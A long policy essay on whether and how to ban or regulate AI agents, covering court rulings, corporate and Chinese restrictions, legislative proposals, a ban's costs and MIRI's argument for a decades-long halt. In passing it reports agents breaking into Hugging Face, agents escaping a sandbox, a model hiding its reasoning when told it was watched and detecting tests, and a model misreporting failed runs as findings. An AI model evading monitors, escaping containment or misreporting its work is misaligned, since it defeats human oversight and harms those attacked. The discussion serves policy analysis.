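The ruling is narrow. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that the outcome depended on the product's architecture, and that designs in which the user's own device contacts the website carry less legal risk. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds that an agent that has greater autonomy, or that contacts the website's servers more directly, could still make its developer liable. Developers thus have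 a legal reason to build agents that send their traffic from the customer's own computer, where websites will find it hardest to distinguish from the customer's. In *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December that a judge in the same lawsuit had narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

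Smith left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and courts can enforce such terms. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to use the same anti-hacking law to stop hiQ Labs from copying public profiles, but then showed that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon relied on its terms when it blocked Meta's AI agent Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after its launch. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains that those terms require agents to identify themselves in their requests to the site, which Amazon complained Muse did not do. Amazon also had a robots.txt file, in which a website lists automated visitors and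 the pages they should not visit. Search Engine Journal counted 99 named agents that the file barred from the whole site. Meta has not published a name for Muse that Amazon could have added, and software can ignore the file. Muse uses a real browser, so its visits should look like a customer's, but Amazon recognised them and has not explained how.

Amazon, a very large company, managed to keep Muse, a well-known product, out of its store. A small shop may not have the means to do the same, and a hobbyist's agent, with a single user and no brand, would be harder to recognise than Muse. Amazon also had commercial reasons to act. It has its own shopping agent, and in 2025 it earned more than $68 billion from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. If governments left enforcement to websites, the websites would exclude the agents that threatened their revenue and admit the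 rest. A draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would limit even this enforcement by stopping large platforms from unreasonably blocking authorised agents, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

Payment firms could instead require the cardholder to confirm every purchase, for example with a code sent to a phone. They wouldn't need to detect agents, because a person would have to approve each payment. But a user could get around the requirement by letting the agent read the codes. The requirement would also have no effect on agents that never buy anything, including any that break into servers.

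### Employers, state bodies and users

China has imposed the broadest restrictions on using an agent so far, although they cover only certain workplaces. The agent, OpenClaw, can clear an inbox, book restaurants and check its user in for flights. It became extremely popular in China in early 2026. That March, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that some notices also barred staff from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to military families. Other notices only required employees to get approval first.

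Officials were worried about data leaks and cyberattacks, since OpenClaw needs broad access to private files and can communicate with the outside world. They did not object to autonomy itself. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that a government body published advice on using the program safely, such as granting it minimal permissions and keeping activity logs on. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications. The notices were private, so outsiders can't easily judge how many people obeyed them. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said agents were spreading faster than regulators could respond, even though China's regulators usually react to new technologies with extraordinary speed.

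A private employer, Alibaba, had yet another motive when it barred its staff from using Claude Code in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reports that Alibaba classed the program as high-risk after discovering that Anthropic had used hidden code to track Chinese users. Alibaba had released its own version of OpenClaw months earlier, so it was objecting to Anthropic rather than to AI agents in general.

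Employers can enforce a ban on AI agents fairly well on machines they own. They can list the installed software, watch network traffic, and dismiss people who disobey. But an employee can still run an agent at home on a personal laptop, where nobody has comparable powers. If the agent uses an open-weight model running on the laptop, no developer or cloud host has a record of it, and its web traffic comes from its owner's IP address. The police would mostly learn of it after it had hurt someone, and by then laws against fraud or hacking might well apply anyway.

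A ban would therefore work best against the hosted products of large companies and worst against private loops. How much that matters depends on where the danger comes from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside a frontier developer, and there are only a few such companies, which inspectors could visit. But criminals would keep their home-made loops, while law-abiding people, including defenders like Hugging Face's own security staff, would give theirs up.

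### Narrower bans

Lawmakers could instead prohibit particular kinds of agent. The polls' option on autonomous code writing would do this, and so would the rule Mitchell and colleagues propose. Running code leaves a record, so an inspector could check for it more easily than for a subgoal. But coding assistants routinely run the code they write to test it, and banning this would remove most of their usefulness. Mitchell and colleagues' rule also has a loophole, because it depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". If a developer permits an agent to do anything on the internet, almost nothing is beyond its constraints.

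A law would have to set the constraints itself. For example, it could require that code written by a model run only in a sandbox until a named person approves it for use elsewhere. That is specific enough to enforce, at least against companies. But the rule would work only if that person actually reviewed the code, and one employee who signs off thousands of changes a day isn't doing that. It would also be undermined if agents could escape the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did.

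Banning agents from AI research is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, faster than people can check the results. This ban looks easier to enforce than a general one because frontier research takes large clusters of chips, which few organisations have. A hobbyist with an open-weight model can't do much of it at home.

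The definition is the weak part of a ban on AI agents. An agent that fixes a fault in data-processing software is doing ordinary programming until someone uses the software to train a model. If the law covered all such work, agents could do hardly any programming at an AI company. If it covered only the invention of new training methods, a researcher could present an agent's idea as their own. A more practical rule would forbid agents to start or alter any training run above a compute threshold without a named person's decision. Inspectors can find a large training run and ask who authorised it. But agents could still do most of the thinking beforehand, which is what worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

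Companies run wholly by AI may be the easiest target to define, because Argentina's government has already written a definition to permit them. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* describes the government's bill, which would create the "automated company", one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company would have to state in its statutes that it is automated and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The bill was in committee in late September 2026. A country that wanted to ban such companies could use the same definition and have its company registry refuse any that met it, without needing to know which model a company used or where it ran.

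But a company could escape that definition by hiring one person for its ordinary operations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that Argentina's own bill already requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Software may not even need a special type of company. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how agreements can direct what a limited liability company in the United States does and give legal effect to an algorithm's output, so an autonomous system could end up with something like many of a legal person's private rights. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found that several states had gone further and changed their business law to accommodate companies operated entirely through computer code. An effective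 ban would have to depend on who or what actually makes a company's decisions, regardless of the people named on its forms.

Having a named human doesn't always mean that someone can be held accountable, either. In *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, Pessarini interviews the lawyer Pablo Serdán, who doubts that courts could easily establish malice or fault when the harm came from algorithms that have no will of their own. The academic proposal behind the Argentine bill included insurance, an off switch and a committee of people who would share liability to address this problem, but according to Pessarini the bill doesn't specify any of them.

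The hardest case would be an organisation that never registers. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* describes a hypothetical AI-run trading organisation whose human owners use blockchain technology to stay anonymous, so the authorities can find nobody to hold responsible. Refusing to register it would achieve nothing. To buy shares in ordinary companies, though, it would still need banks and brokers, and the law could forbid them to deal with any customer that has no identifiable person behind it.

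## What would a ban on AI agents cost, and could narrower rules do the job?

If AI agents were banned, people could still use chatbots to plan a trip or write a program, but they would have to make the bookings or run the program themselves. The loss from a ban is therefore the difference between having an agent do these tasks and doing them with a chatbot's help. Almost all published figures compare agents with earlier agents or with professionals working alone, so they don't measure this loss.

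### What agents do now

Much of what agents do is clerical. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Agents can also take on much larger projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype that boots on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. One engineer pasting a chatbot's answers into files probably could not do that in eight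 days.

Programmers would probably lose the most from a ban. Anthropic's finance chief says Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Google's figure is 75% of new code, and Microsoft's chief executive has put the share at 20 to 30% in the company's repositories and some projects. These figures measure different things, and they overstate what a ban would take away, because a chatbot can write code too. An agent also runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that agents and developers at Google finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, but this is a single example that Google chose.

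Researchers often measure AI agents by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can finish. On METR's benchmark, the best models now complete software tasks of up to sixteen hours about half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the benchmark contains only software tasks. At 80% success, the figure falls to about four hours. Using data that Google and OpenAI have released about their own work, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests.

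Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Real work is also messier than tasks that a computer can grade. Still, a company that gives agents thousands of nine-minute jobs a day could save a great deal of time if someone can identify the fifth of those jobs that went wrong.

A small experiment measured productivity more directly. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, the result shows the gain from a better model, not from having an agent at all. But it suggests that a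 ban would sacrifice more productivity with each new model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Work that still needs a person

The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

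Epoch published another round in November, with newer models among the six it tested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. However, Epoch had earlier removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered makes them look a little worse than they are.

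Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index for which human judges compared agents' work on real projects, from architecture to video editing, with the work of paid professionals. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began.

A ban today would cost less than the shares of code written by agents suggest. The loss would be largest in programming, where software can easily test an agent's work, and smaller where a person has to check everything anyway. Forecasts of future trade also overstate the cost of a ban. Morgan Stanley expects AI shopping assistants to account for up to $385 billion of American online sales by 2030, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, but most of those shoppers would presumably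 buy much the same things without an assistant.

Banning AI agents could slow AI research, which many supporters of a ban would welcome. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though Naam notes that some economists think higher spending explains much of it. If METR is right, a ban would slow AI research considerably. This would delay results that some people want soon, but for those who fear recursive self-improvement, slowing research is the purpose of a ban.

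### Would a ban disarm defenders?

Security teams use agents to search their own software for flaws, write fixes and reconstruct attacks, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. If a ban took these agents away and criminals ignored it, defenders could be worse off than with no ban.

Attackers would still have capable agents at first. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. When a ban took effect, criminals would therefore keep agents roughly half a year behind the frontier, while law-abiding defenders would have none. If the ban stopped developers everywhere from building better agents, the criminals' agents would improve only slowly. Under a national ban, foreign developers would keep releasing new models, and the criminals' advantage over defenders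 would grow.

Another condition is that defenders need agents, not just good advice. A chatbot can read a program and point to a suspicious line. To find out whether the line is a flaw, someone has to run the program with odd inputs, see what breaks and adjust, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent automates this process, so the condition probably holds for finding flaws. It holds less clearly for simple precautions such as removing old passwords.

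The fixes then have to reach the people who need them. A company that runs its own website can repair it within hours, but a hospital may use the same scanner for fifteen years without updating its software. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. For software that people rarely update, giving both attackers and defenders better agents could favour the attackers, and a ban that removed even some of those agents might help.

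Finally, the argument assumes a ban without exceptions. A government could license defenders to use agents. Anthropic already does something similar with two versions of one model. According to Hindustan Times, the general public gets Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2. But defenders would need a licence before an attack, because a victim can't wait for an application to be approved. Regulators would also have to decide who counts as a defender, even though an agent that finds a flaw in order to fix it could just as well exploit it.

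A ban would also have some security benefit, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company that would probably have obeyed it. But criminals almost certainly cause far more break-ins than laboratory accidents do, so for everyday cybersecurity a ban without exemptions looks likely to do more harm than good. It could still make sense to someone who mainly fears a catastrophe that starts inside a frontier developer.

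### Could AI that only answers replace agents?

The idea of limiting AI to giving answers predates today's chatbots. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He argued that even very powerful AI could work this way.

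Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without having goals in it. It combines a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system should consider several theories at once and weight each by how well the evidence supports it, so that it does not become overconfident in one.

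A small made-up example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process could cause an explosion. One theory, with a weight of 80%, puts the chance at 1%. A rival theory, with a weight of 20%, puts it at 50%. A system that relied on the likelier theory would answer 1%. Scientist AI would average them:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

That is nearly 11%, which would make most people stop and investigate.

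Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail to make agents safer without replacing them. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. But their paper is a research plan and does not demonstrate a system of frontier size. Averaging over every plausible theory would take far too much computation for any realistic question, so the design depends on approximations, whose errors could matter most in unusual situations.

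In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen had already explained why developers might not stick to such designs. He argued that users who let the AI act will outcompete those who don't, because a person who has to read each answer and carry it out slows everything down. He also argued that a system that can choose its actions becomes better at answering questions too, because it can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how to use its computing time.

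The history since then mostly supports him. Companies began with chatbots and then gave them tools. The Decoder reports that Google's chief executive now speaks of a shift to "agentic workflows" with increasing autonomy. The same pressure would apply to Scientist AI. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, and have another program carry out each action it names.

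But Branwen's argument applies when agents are unrestricted. If a law made agents unprofitable for large companies, those companies would have a reason to build good answering systems. These systems would replace agents best in tasks where thinking is the hard part, such as diagnosing a disease or proving a theorem, because acting on the answer takes a person little time. They would work badly for updating 10,000 customer records, because nearly all of that job is making the changes.

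### Two American bills

Some bills in Congress would regulate agents without banning them, and one of these, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would help them spread. The June 2026 draft (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers the right to have an agent of their choice act for them there. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

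In return for access, agents would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. They could not favour themselves at the user's expense, sell the user's data or pass their authority to another agent without permission, and they would have to keep records of what they did. Users could not sign these duties away. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so the provider of a popular agent that misused data could face a large fine.

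Goodman sees the target as double agents, assistants that a platform offers to shoppers but that work for the platform. She also warns that keeping agents faithful, and checking that they are, is a very hard technical problem. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and visit a site as the user, which is roughly how Perplexity's Comet works.

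The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for agents on an organisation's own network. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, lists keeping an inventory of every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time, and cutting off its access when necessary. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

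Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to a pause. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a pause is not a safeguard". His reason is that a pause does not list the agents already on a hospital's network. This is a fair criticism of the state moratoriums on data centres he was discussing, but it doesn't apply to an agent ban, which would require the hospital to remove those agents.

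### Approval, identity and liability

Three other rules could stand alone or form part of a bill: requiring a person to approve high-stakes actions, giving every agent a verifiable identity, and making someone pay for the harm agents do. The table shows how all five measures would apply to four cases.

| Rule | An agent books a much dearer hotel than its user wanted | An agent passes its user's data to advertisers | Test agents escape from a laboratory | A criminal's home-made agent breaks into a company |
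|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Breaches the agent's duties, but the bill does not settle who pays | Forbidden for registered agents | No effect | No effect |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No effect | May help an employer notice | Helps if the laboratory adopts the standards | May help the company notice |
| Human approval | Prevents it if the user reads the price | Little effect | Helps only if the agents can't get around it | No effect |
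| Agent identity | Shows whose agent it was | Shows whose agent it was | Little effect | Little effect |
| Liability | Compensates the user | Discourages it | Gives the laboratory a reason for care | Works only if police find the criminal |

Requiring approval takes little time if it applies to few actions. If a job has 200 steps, three of which involve a payment or a deletion, and each decision takes a person 20 seconds, approving those three takes a minute. Approving all 200 takes 67 minutes, longer than the roughly 40 minutes Astra needs for an average OSWorld task, and nobody would read the last hundred carefully. But a rule for high-stakes actions misses harm that builds up in small steps, such as ninety purchases of ten euros. It also needs a checkpoint outside the agent's control, such as a bank's, because an agent that has taken over a server can skip a confirmation screen on that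 server.

Gottheimer compares agent identity to a driver's licence. CyberScoop reports that Warner's June draft would require providers to link each agent to its human operator. This would help shops decide which agents to admit and help victims complain to the right company. It would do little about agents that conceal their identity or have escaped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and they could have used a stolen identity too. GoDaddy and Infoblox, two of the Stop Rogue AI Act's supporters, also have a business interest in the bill, because they work with the internet's domain-name system and hope the new identity standards will build on it.

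Liability is the most flexible of these rules, because it doesn't require lawmakers to predict what will go wrong. A company that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to test and monitor them. The difficulty is deciding who should pay. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The cause could be the vague request, an error by the agent, or prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions planted in a web page. The user, the provider, the platform or the seller could bear the loss, and Warner's bill does not assign it to any of them. There is a good case for starting with the provider, because it can test an agent thousands of times before selling it, which an ordinary user can't do.

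Liability fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, or when there is nobody left to sue. People who fear losing control of AI worry about those cases, and preventing them means acting before the harm. Sen. Mark Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). That comes closer to addressing what went wrong in July, although most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to deploy. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran goes further and would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, Axios reports. Such an order would apply to the model itself, whether or not anyone had turned it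 into an agent.

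## Why halt AI for decades and not for months?

Ordering a company to shut down a dangerous model makes sense if the fault lies in that model. People who want a decades-long shutdown think the fault lies in how developers build every frontier model, and that nobody yet knows a better way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has made the most detailed case for a long halt. It runs roughly as follows:

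1. Superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic.
2. Nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment.
3. Developers may pass a point of no return, after which people could not recover from a failure, without noticing it.
4. Therefore governments should halt frontier development soon, under an agreement that can last for decades.

The length of the halt depends mostly on the second premise. If researchers could expect to solve alignment by 2030, the danger of superintelligence would still be a reason to halt AI, and the lack of warning would be a reason to do so early, but neither would justify a halt of decades.

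### The danger of present methods

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. A trained model contains hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can read them well enough to explain a particular choice or edit them to give the model a chosen goal. A model can therefore behave well in training and still act unexpectedly when its situation changes. If it were far more capable than people, it might kill them to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

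The MIRI Technical Governance Team supports this premise by pointing to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models lie and exploit flaws in their tests despite developers' efforts to stop them. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but they don't show that catastrophe is the most likely result. The team acknowledges that it does not fully defend its claim that developers will fail to solve alignment in time. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt, since governments demand strict precautions against far smaller risks from nuclear power.

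Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle 90% of their non-zero answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

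People who work on these risks are more worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The mean was 34%, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, not only AI.

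One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of views, had given them memos by prominent people with those views, and had then presented the answers as what the field's leaders think. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The selection may have pushed the estimates down as well as up. A second critic listed groups outside the circle that dominated the event, including academic machine-learning researchers, MIRI's own circle and campaigners for a pause. The last two groups would probably have given higher estimates. Taken as a whole, the survey also supports MIRI less than the 25% figure does alone. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and they disagreed about how well alignment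 research was going.

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and not even the American president could stop them. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the risk is much lower because they will take some care, but he considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

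Christiano also says that any such number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a model or a set of comparable past cases to calculate it from. His own numbers have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was saying that the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He had been surprised by how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and by evidence that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and oversight they would need to stop later, but he does not conclude that the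 world must stop for decades.

Amodei thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and that they can make it very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. MIRI could agree that the risk depends on people's choices, since its first premise concerns only present methods, but it doubts that anyone will find better methods soon.

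### How long would alignment take?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team does not estimate how long a halt would have to last, but it says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and might still not be enough. Researchers have to solve the problem and also know that they have solved it, and some of the hardest failures may appear only in systems too powerful for anyone to correct. Governments would also want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

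Uncertainty about how long alignment will take can favour a long halt. Suppose political leaders see a 40% chance that it will take less than five years, a 30% chance that it will take between five and twenty, and a 30% chance that it will take longer. A five-year halt would then have a 60% chance of ending too early, and a twenty-year halt would have a 30% chance. An agreement without a fixed term could end after four years if researchers succeeded quickly, and continue if they didn't. If leaders instead saw a 90% chance of success within five years, the ability to continue would matter much less.

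There is little evidence for any particular number of years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time and proposes about a decade of slower development, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A reader of the group's work suggested that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

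Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about what counts as success. Amodei is talking about greatly reducing the risk, while Lifland wants high confidence that a superintelligent system would be aligned. Two years could be enough to greatly reduce the risk but far too short to reach that level of confidence.

### Could the danger pass unnoticed?

MIRI argues that governments shouldn't wait to order a halt until a model looks dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspection. A system that could do AI research might also find ways to build powerful AI with fewer chips, which would undermine an agreement that works by limiting chips.

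Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra support MIRI's view that danger is hard to detect. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that about half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect the test. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading the reasoning it wrote down, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

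Christiano thinks companies' risk assessments would probably not catch a rapid loss of control in time. He fears that a more capable group of agents could start with an attack like the one on Hugging Face and keep gaining control until people could no longer recover. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but describes several ways such an attack could end less badly. For instance, the agents might stop once they reached their target score, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

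Tests cannot currently establish that a model is safe, but a disaster could still be preceded by warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, and Amodei names it as one of two things that convinced him to call for slower development. The other was how much AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could leave governments too little time to act on the next warning.

Unreliable tests could also make a halt longer. If no test can distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only when watched, nobody can tell when it is safe to resume. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests several possible conditions for resuming, including a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. Researchers would need years to build such a record even if someone had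 the right idea tomorrow.

### "We must" or "we must be able to"

MIRI's researchers do not always distinguish between a halt that will last decades and one that might. Their full report lists "halting for decades" among the parts of the plan that might seem extreme but that they believe are necessary. In a shorter statement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says only that governments should design the halt to last for decades "should we need that much time". A commenter on LessWrong complained that the report blurred "we need to halt for decades" with "we might need to halt for decades", and accepted only the weaker claim. MIRI's premises also support only the weaker claim, because one of them is that nobody knows how long alignment will take.

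How long a halt must last affects what people should do during it. If it has to last forty years, slow projects such as raising human intelligence become worth starting, and finishing a piece of alignment research two years earlier matters little. If it might end after five years, faster alignment research could end it much sooner. The commenter therefore thought MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research were too broad, since they would also slow alignment research.

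An option to stop is also much easier to support than a decision to stop. The July 2026 petition by AI company employees, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society "may need the option to buy time". People could sign it without agreeing that the time had come to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the ability to halt AI for decades is much harder to achieve than the ability to slow it down for a few months. Even governments that hoped to lift the halt early would have to create institutions that could outlast the politicians who set them up.

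The option in the polls to shut AI down "for decades until something changes radically" sounds like a commitment to decades, so someone who accepted the weaker form of MIRI's argument could reasonably have voted against it.

### Waiting for smarter people

The polls' example of a radical change is genetic enhancement of intelligence. The hope is that more intelligent people could solve alignment even if people today never would.

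A commenter argued for this idea in a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The commenter imagined a world in which everyone's IQ was three standard deviations (45 points) lower. People there would probably never have recognised the dangers of superintelligence, even if they eventually built it. Likewise, if everyone's IQ were 45 points higher, people might have options that nobody can think of now. The average person would then score as high as roughly one person in 740 does today. The commenter also compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk or tired.

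The most plausible method of raising human intelligence is germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm. A very large number of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them slightly, so a big improvement would require choosing or editing many at once. One researcher in the discussion, writing as kman, thinks germline engineering is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades.

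Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is much harder because the edits have to reach cells throughout a fully grown brain. Kman co-wrote an article arguing that this might be possible and now calls it very overly optimistic. Some people hope brain implants like Neuralink's could raise intelligence, but Kokotajlo does not expect them to produce anything like a 45-point gain. Another idea is to copy wise people's brains into computers and run the copies at high speed, but this would first require far better ways to scan and simulate a brain.

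Relying on germline engineering would make the shutdown very long. If doctors could use it safely in 2046, children born the following year would turn 25 and start work on alignment only in 2072, 46 years from now. Even if the technique were ready today, the wait would be more than two decades.

The length of the halt also depends on how many enhanced people the exit condition requires. A few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough to solve a technical problem. The commenter also wanted a wiser society, which means raising the intelligence of most people. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even after 60. Most people would have to accept a practice they now find repugnant, and he expects that to happen only after the first enhanced children have grown up.

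The plan might also not work as hoped. Some genetic variants associated with high test scores do not cause them, and nobody knows what would happen to a person with far more of the favourable variants than anyone alive. Some might damage health. High test scores also don't guarantee good judgement. Kokotajlo points out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent, and he worries that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The commenter thought most enhanced people would want to stop anyone who tried.

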